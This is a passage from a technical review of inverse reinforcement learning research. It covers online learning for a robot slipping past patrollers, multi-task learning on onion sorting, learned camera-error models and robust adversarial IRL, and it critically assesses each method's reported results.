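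In simulation, they ran 100 trials for each setting and gave I2RL one five-step trajectory per session. The batch method received the same trajectories all at once. With a full view of the patrol, I2RL succeeded in about 65% of runs, while the batch method did not exceed 40% at any level of visibility.

Most of this gain came from speed, since the two methods ended up with similar accuracy, though I2RL was slightly less accurate at first. Each run had a time limit based on the average time needed to watch the patrol, learn from it, and let the patrollers go round twice. The limit was 110 seconds with a full view and 1,650 seconds when the learner could see 30% of the patrol. I2RL ran out of time in fewer than 4% of runs. The batch method did so in about 10% of runs with a full view and in more than half with low visibility.

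Timeouts don't explain the whole difference. With a full view, the success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points but the timeout rates by no more than 10. One likely reason is that a robot that finishes learning early has more chances to get past, even if the slower robot also finishes within the limit. Arora and colleagues say other factors played a secondary role but don't identify them.

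Keeping the weights from one session to the next also made learning faster and the results less variable than starting each session from random weights, although average accuracy was similar. With low visibility, the time I2RL spent learning was a disadvantage compared with a robot that picked random weights and did no learning, but I2RL did much better than that robot when visibility was higher.

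Arora and colleagues also compared I2RL with an online version of GAIL, a method that trains a neural network to imitate the expert's policy directly. GAIL's learned behaviour accuracy never rose above 52%, even with a full view, and it needed many more trajectories than I2RL to make up for hidden data. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the batch method, because Arora and colleagues adapted GAIL for online use themselves and neural networks tend to do badly with so little data.

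The physical tests used TurtleBots, small wheeled robots, with depth cameras and coloured boxes on top so that the learner could track them. There were 50 trials for each number of trajectories. In the main layout, where less than 30% of the route was visible, I2RL's success rate was close to 40% and consistently higher than the batch method's. In a larger two-room layout with 18% of the route visible, I2RL's success rate reached 35% after about 22 trajectories (110 observed steps).

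That was about 10 percentage points better than the batch method, or roughly five more successes in 50 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference in timeouts is much more convincing, with under 10% for I2RL and over 40% for the batch method. The robot still failed in about two-thirds of its attempts with I2RL, far too often for practical use.

The larger layout also shows a limit of the refitting rule. The patrollers there have a weight of −1 on being inside a room, but I2RL's weights are always positive, so it can't recover that reward exactly. The theorem doesn't cover this layout either, although Arora and colleagues suggest it may. The robot could still predict the patrols well enough to succeed sometimes, perhaps because a near-zero weight on rooms has a similar effect to a negative one.

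### Later online methods

I2RL depends on features that a designer has chosen. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) list Arora's work among the earlier online methods with this restriction. They replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which their learner updates after every observation instead of after every trajectory. The learner also tracks how sharply the error changes with each parameter, which lets it make larger and more accurate updates. In simulated benchmark tasks, this method outperformed several leading IRL methods. It assumes that the learner sees all of the expert's states and actions, so it does not replace I2RL when part of the route is hidden.

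*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) covers the case where the expert has not finished the task. One example is working out where a gunman is heading in time to evacuate people who are hiding. The learner uses its current policy to simulate the rest of the trajectory, much as Arora's learner fills in movements hidden behind a corner. It then compares the completed trajectory with one it simulated from the start. Because a single unfinished trajectory contains little information, the learner starts from weights learned on related tasks.

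Each step of a trajectory depends on the one before, so Liu and Zhu do not assume independent data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, they prove that the total regret after T steps grows no faster than log T, so the average regret approaches zero. Their theory fits a continuous patrol better than I2RL's, but their learner must observe every step so far.

*Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021) describes a Bayesian alternative to expectation-maximisation for learning from partly hidden data. It reports large improvements in accuracy and running time over an earlier expectation-maximisation method for occlusion. The new method also allows for perception errors, provided that their frequency is already known.

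Arora and colleagues listed unknown transition probabilities as a problem for future work. The robot in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) learns them, along with the reward, from its own attempts at the task. The demonstrations contain what the robot observed before and after each step, but not the expert's actions. This method suits a robot that can practise the task itself, but Arora's robot can't practise being a patroller. It would have to learn how the patrollers move by watching the part of the route it can see.

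## What if the demonstrations mix several preferences or are misperceived?

A robot that sees a whole demonstration can still learn the wrong reward function if the people it watches switch between ways of doing the job, or if it misinterprets what its camera records. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee developed a method for each problem, and Arora's dissertation adds a third method that needs no hand-designed reward features. The main test task was sorting onions.

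### The onion-sorting task

Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2021), in *Min-Max Entropy Inverse RL of Multiple Tasks*, describe a visit to a farm's processing shed, where workers removed blemished onions from a line. Sometimes they picked up and inspected each onion. At other times they rolled the onions by hand to expose more of the surface, and picked out only the bad ones. Rolling lets a worker judge many onions at once, but less accurately.

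In the laboratory version, people demonstrate both techniques on video. The neural network YOLO finds the onions and classifies them as blemished or sound, and a second network, SA-Net, turns the images into a sequence of states. The learner is Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints and a reach of about 1.25 metres. To imitate a moving line, the researchers make each batch of onions disappear after a fixed time, so a slow sorter misses some.

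The two techniques have the same states, actions and features, and differ only in their reward weights. For example, one feature records inspecting a new onion, and another records judging several onions by rolling them. Ordinary IRL would fit a single set of weights to all the demonstrations. If half used inspection and half used rolling, those weights would describe a sorter who does some of each, which matches neither technique.

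### Separating the preferences

The learner therefore has to sort the trajectories into clusters and find a reward function for each. Two earlier methods did this. EM-MLIRL requires the number of clusters to be set in advance. DPM-BIRL uses a Dirichlet process, a probability model in which the number of clusters can grow with the data.

Min-max entropy multi-task IRL also determines the number of clusters automatically. It applies maximum entropy IRL within each cluster but favours low entropy in the clusters' shares of the data, which favours explaining the data with few reward functions. For example, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, for four equal clusters, 0.69 for two equal clusters, and 0 for a single cluster.

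On its own, the second goal would put every trajectory in one cluster. The method combines both goals in one optimisation problem and adjusts the reward weights and cluster assignments together, which avoids solving the whole maximum entropy problem again each time the clusters change. It weights the two goals equally, which is a modelling choice. A heavier penalty on extra clusters could merge distinct preferences.

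*Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Habryka, 2018) assumes that the reward functions for different tasks lie close to their average, so what the learner finds out about one task helps with the others. In a grid world, the method could imitate a new task from one demonstration, while single-task methods needed hundreds. Arora's method does not need the reward functions to be similar, so it suits a shed where some workers value accuracy and others value speed.

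### Label bias

Arora and colleagues chose maximum entropy partly to avoid label bias, a flaw in methods that calculate a trajectory's probability one action at a time. These methods can assign a trajectory a lower probability just because it passes through more points where the expert has a choice.

Suppose a sorter can leave an onion alone, for a total reward of 1, or pick it up and then finish in either of two ways, each with a total reward of 1.2. A method with label bias makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of the best total reward it can lead to. Picking up the onion gets a probability of 0.55, but the two ways of finishing split this equally, so each of those trajectories gets 0.275. Leaving the onion alone gets 0.45, which makes the trajectory with the lowest reward the most probable. Maximum entropy IRL compares whole trajectories instead, and gives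 0.29 to leaving the onion alone and 0.355 to each of the others.

The researchers checked for the bias with 75 expert trajectories on a 10-by-10 grid. Under Bayesian IRL, the correlation between a trajectory's total reward and the logarithm of its probability was 0.18, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Under maximum entropy it was exactly 1, but this follows from the formula, so only the Bayesian figure is an experimental finding. The new method estimates feature expectations by simulating a policy for each cluster, so it follows the formula only approximately.

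### How well did the robot sort?

In simulation, the min-max method allowed for four clusters and correctly found two in most runs, but only one in a few. DPM-BIRL mostly found three. The researchers then added a meaningless third behaviour, in which the sorter keeps turning to new onions without inspecting any. The min-max method found three clusters in two-thirds of these data sets and four in the rest. The "true" reward weights in these tests came from running IRL on example behaviour, so the tests show that the method can recover known weights but don't show whether those weights describe what real sorters want.

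For the physical test, Sawyer learned from the human videos and sorted three batches of eight onions with each technique. Half of the onions were blemished. Precision is the share of binned onions that really are blemished. The results for careful sorting, from Arora's dissertation, were:

| Sorter | Blemished onions binned (of 12) | Good onions binned (of 12) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 0 | 100% |
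| Min-max entropy | 7 | 1 | 87.5% |
| DPM-BIRL | 7 | 3 | 70% |
| EM-MLIRL | 6 | 3 | 66.7% |
| Online min-max entropy | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The gap between 87.5% and 70% is two onions. If both methods were equally likely to bin a good onion and made four such mistakes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. In the rolling test, the min-max method and DPM-BIRL both matched the expert's counts exactly. The physical test therefore shows that the robot can reproduce both techniques, but it is too small to rank the methods. The simulations are better evidence for the new method, whose policies consistently lost less value than DPM-BIRL's when there were three behaviours.

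The min-max method's main drawback was its running time. With 96 trajectories, it took about 49 seconds, compared with 12 for DPM-BIRL and 265 for EM-MLIRL. The online version works in sessions, like I2RL, and each session passes each cluster's reward weights and share of the data, along with the total number of trajectories, to the next. This version cut computing time by up to 75% without losing accuracy, which brings it close to DPM-BIRL's speed.

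The online version also binned one more blemished onion than the expert with each technique. Arora attributes this to the robot finishing learning sooner, which gave it more time to sort before the onions disappeared, so the extra onions are weak evidence of how well it learned the expert's preferences. One weakness of the online version is that each session assigns only its new trajectories to clusters, so a trajectory put in the wrong cluster early on stays in that cluster's average.

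### Learning how the camera goes wrong

Camera errors can make sensible behaviour look strange. If the camera misses a blemish, the robot sees a person throw away what looks like a good onion. The robot may also confuse an onion held just above the table with one held up for inspection, because the two positions are close together.

An observation model gives the probability of perceiving one state and action when another occurred. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, used such a model to infer a patrolling robot's movements partly from their sound. But the method required the observation model in advance, and a robot rarely has an accurate description of its perception errors.

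In *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, presented at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning, Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2023) removed this requirement with a method called RIMEO. RIMEO uses the confidence scores that neural networks attach to their classifications. In each session, the learner averages the scores for each state and action it has perceived, estimates the observation model from these averages, and uses the model to infer the reward function.

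Estimating a separate error rate for every pair of true and perceived events would take far too much data. RIMEO describes each event by a few yes-or-no observation features, such as whether the onion is blemished and whether it went into the bin, and gives each feature its own probability of being perceived correctly. It assumes the errors are independent, so it can multiply the probabilities. If the camera gets the first feature right with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7, the probability that it gets both right is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability that it gets only the first right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

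The learner must infer the individual probabilities from such products, and many combinations may fit. Suppose the only information available is that both features are right with probability 0.63. The individual probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.7, or 0.7 and 0.9, or 1 and 0.63. RIMEO picks the pair with the highest entropy, about 0.79 for each. This is a reasonable guess, but it isn't the true pair in this example. Scores for other events add constraints and can bring the estimate closer to the true values.

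Next, the learner weighs the possible true events. Suppose it sees what looks like a good onion go into the bin, its camera gets blemishes wrong 30% of the time, and its current reward weights make binning a blemished onion four times as likely as binning a good one. The weight is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 that the onion was really blemished and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 that it was really good. The learner counts the event as 0.63 of a blemished onion and 0.37 of a good one, adds these fractions to its running feature expectations, and refits the reward weights.

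This corrects many camera errors, but it can also misread real behaviour. If a sorter sometimes throws out good onions on purpose, perhaps because they are too small, the learner will treat some of those choices as camera errors.

RIMEO also depends on confidence scores that match the network's actual accuracy. A network that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time would make the learner rely far too heavily on its camera. The method's convergence proof doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the averaged scores approach the true observation model as data accumulate.

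The proof also multiplies errors in the observation model by the length of the longest trajectory and the number of observation features. The onion task has eight observation features, and the simulated trajectories had three steps, so an error of 0.05 adds 3 × 8 × 0.05 = 1.2 to the permitted gap between feature expectations. The proof scales those expectations to lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1 and this limit guarantees nothing.

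### RIMEO's results

Arora and colleagues compared RIMEO with a simpler version that treats the camera's output as correct when it estimates the observation model. They also tested adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. One produces behaviour, and the other, which contains the reward function, learns to distinguish that behaviour from the expert's.

On the human sorting videos, RIMEO reached a learned behaviour accuracy of 96%. The simpler version levelled off at about 70%, and AIRL never exceeded 48%. The task has 22 states, so the robot would choose the expert's action in roughly 21, 15 and 11 of them, respectively. RIMEO took 97 seconds on average, the simpler version 86 seconds and AIRL about eight minutes.

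The comparison with the simpler version is more informative because the two methods differ only in how they estimate the observation model. Arora and colleagues say RIMEO did better because it can generalise to states and actions missing from the demonstration. AIRL's task was harder because it had to learn its own features from little data, while RIMEO started with 11 hand-made reward features. Arora suggests giving AIRL the same features as a follow-up test.

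In a sorting test with 24 simulated onions, RIMEO binned eight blemished onions and one good one, for a precision of 88.9%. The simpler version binned eight blemished and three good (72.7%), and AIRL five blemished and four good (55.6%). The best two methods again differ by two onions. In both the paper and the dissertation, the results table swaps the labels for good and blemished onions left on the table. As labeled, the results show the expert missing 12 blemished onions, and so finding only 37% of them. The printed figure of 58.3% is correct only if the expert missed five.

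RIMEO also did better than the other methods in a simplified patrol task in which the learner often misread forward moves and right turns.

The researchers acknowledge that the features may not be independent and that this may explain why the learned observation model was never exact. They found an average correlation of only 0.03 between pairs of features, but this is weak evidence of independence because positive and negative correlations can cancel out in an average. The multiplication requires the camera's errors to be independent, not the features themselves. A camera that wrongly sees an onion go back to the table will usually also fail to see it go into the bin.

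### Learning without hand-made features

Arora's last method, robust-AIRL, replaces hand-made reward features with AIRL's neural network. Ordinary AIRL trains on the camera's observations, but robust-AIRL first samples trajectories that could have produced those observations, then trains on the samples.

The method uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one hidden state or action at a time. A candidate state is more probable if it is likely to follow from the previous step, is likely to lead to the next one, suits the learner's current policy and matches the camera data. The learner repeats this until the average output of the network that scores behaviour stabilises, then runs an ordinary round of AIRL training.

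Robots with many joints have too many possible states to list. Dividing each of the 11 dimensions of a simulated hopping robot's state into ten parts would create 100 billion cells. Arora therefore approximates the probabilities with bell curves, which are easy to multiply.

The main tests used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D, and HalfCheetah. The rival method, SSRR, estimates how noise affects performance and searches for a reward function that leads to better behaviour than the demonstrations. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, followed in brackets by the correlation between learned and true rewards.

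| Method | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,810 | 2,700 | 2,507 |
| AIRL, clean data | 2,130 (0.95) | 2,204 (0.94) | 2,251 (0.96) |
| AIRL, noisy data | 702 (0.87) | 848 (0.85) | 750 (0.86) |
| Robust-AIRL, noisy data | 1,810 (0.96) | 1,390 (0.93) | 1,662 (0.94) |
| SSRR, noisy data | 2,050 (0.81) | 1,932 (0.90) | 1,555 (0.87) |

Robust-AIRL recovered between 40% and 78% of the return that AIRL lost to noise. Its rewards were closer to the true ones than SSRR's on all three robots, but SSRR earned higher returns on Hopper and Walker2D. Arora attributes this to their different goals, since SSRR is designed to outperform the demonstrations and robust-AIRL is designed to recover the expert's reward.

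However, the correlations predict behaviour poorly. A reward function can be nearly right on average and still be wrong in the few states where a robot falls over. Noise cut AIRL's returns by more than 60% while the correlations stayed at 0.85 or above. On Hopper, robust-AIRL had a slightly higher correlation than AIRL with clean data but a 15% lower return.

Arora also tried the method on recordings of a person sorting onions, with added noise. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.30 with ordinary AIRL and fell to 0.24 with robust-AIRL. Because the true reward was unknown, Arora measured each policy's error with the reward function that the same method had learned. Since the reward functions differed, we can't tell from these errors which method came closest to the person's preferences.

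All of these tests used simulated noise, and the sampler received the observation model in advance, so they show how robust-AIRL performs when the camera's error patterns are known. The method appears to have been published only in the dissertation, which cites a paper for each of Arora's other methods but none for this one.

### Which limits has other work eased?

Unlike RIMEO, robust-AIRL learns its features instead of needing hand-made ones, but it must be given the observation model, which RIMEO learns. Robust-AIRL also drops RIMEO's yes-or-no observation features, but its version for walking robots still treats the camera's errors in different dimensions as independent.

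Neural networks have done the most to reduce the need for hand-made features. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses them to learn rewards from unsorted demonstrations of several tasks and then infer the reward for a new, similar task. *Multitask Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends AIRL to several tasks and reports better results than leading methods on simulated robots. In Doshi's lab, Suresh, Gui and Doshi adapted AIRL in *Dec-AIRL* so that a robot can learn from demonstrations and then work alongside a person on the same task.

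Removing the need for a known observation model has been harder. Suresh and Doshi's *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* tests its method on a physical robot sorting produce, but the method requires a known observation model. Bogert and Doshi's *A Hierarchical Bayesian model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2021) puts a probability distribution over possible observation models instead of fixing one. It also addresses a problem that RIMEO leaves out: some of what the camera records has nothing to do with the expert. In a simulated shed with other workers, robots and vegetables in view, the learner estimates the source of each observation.

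Banerjee's student Sagar Shrestha returned to noisy demonstrations in a master's thesis, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations* (2025). Shrestha combined AIRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations and tested the resulting methods in four simulated environments. They handled noise well when learning the reward but less well when reproducing the expert's behaviour, much as robust-AIRL had on Hopper.
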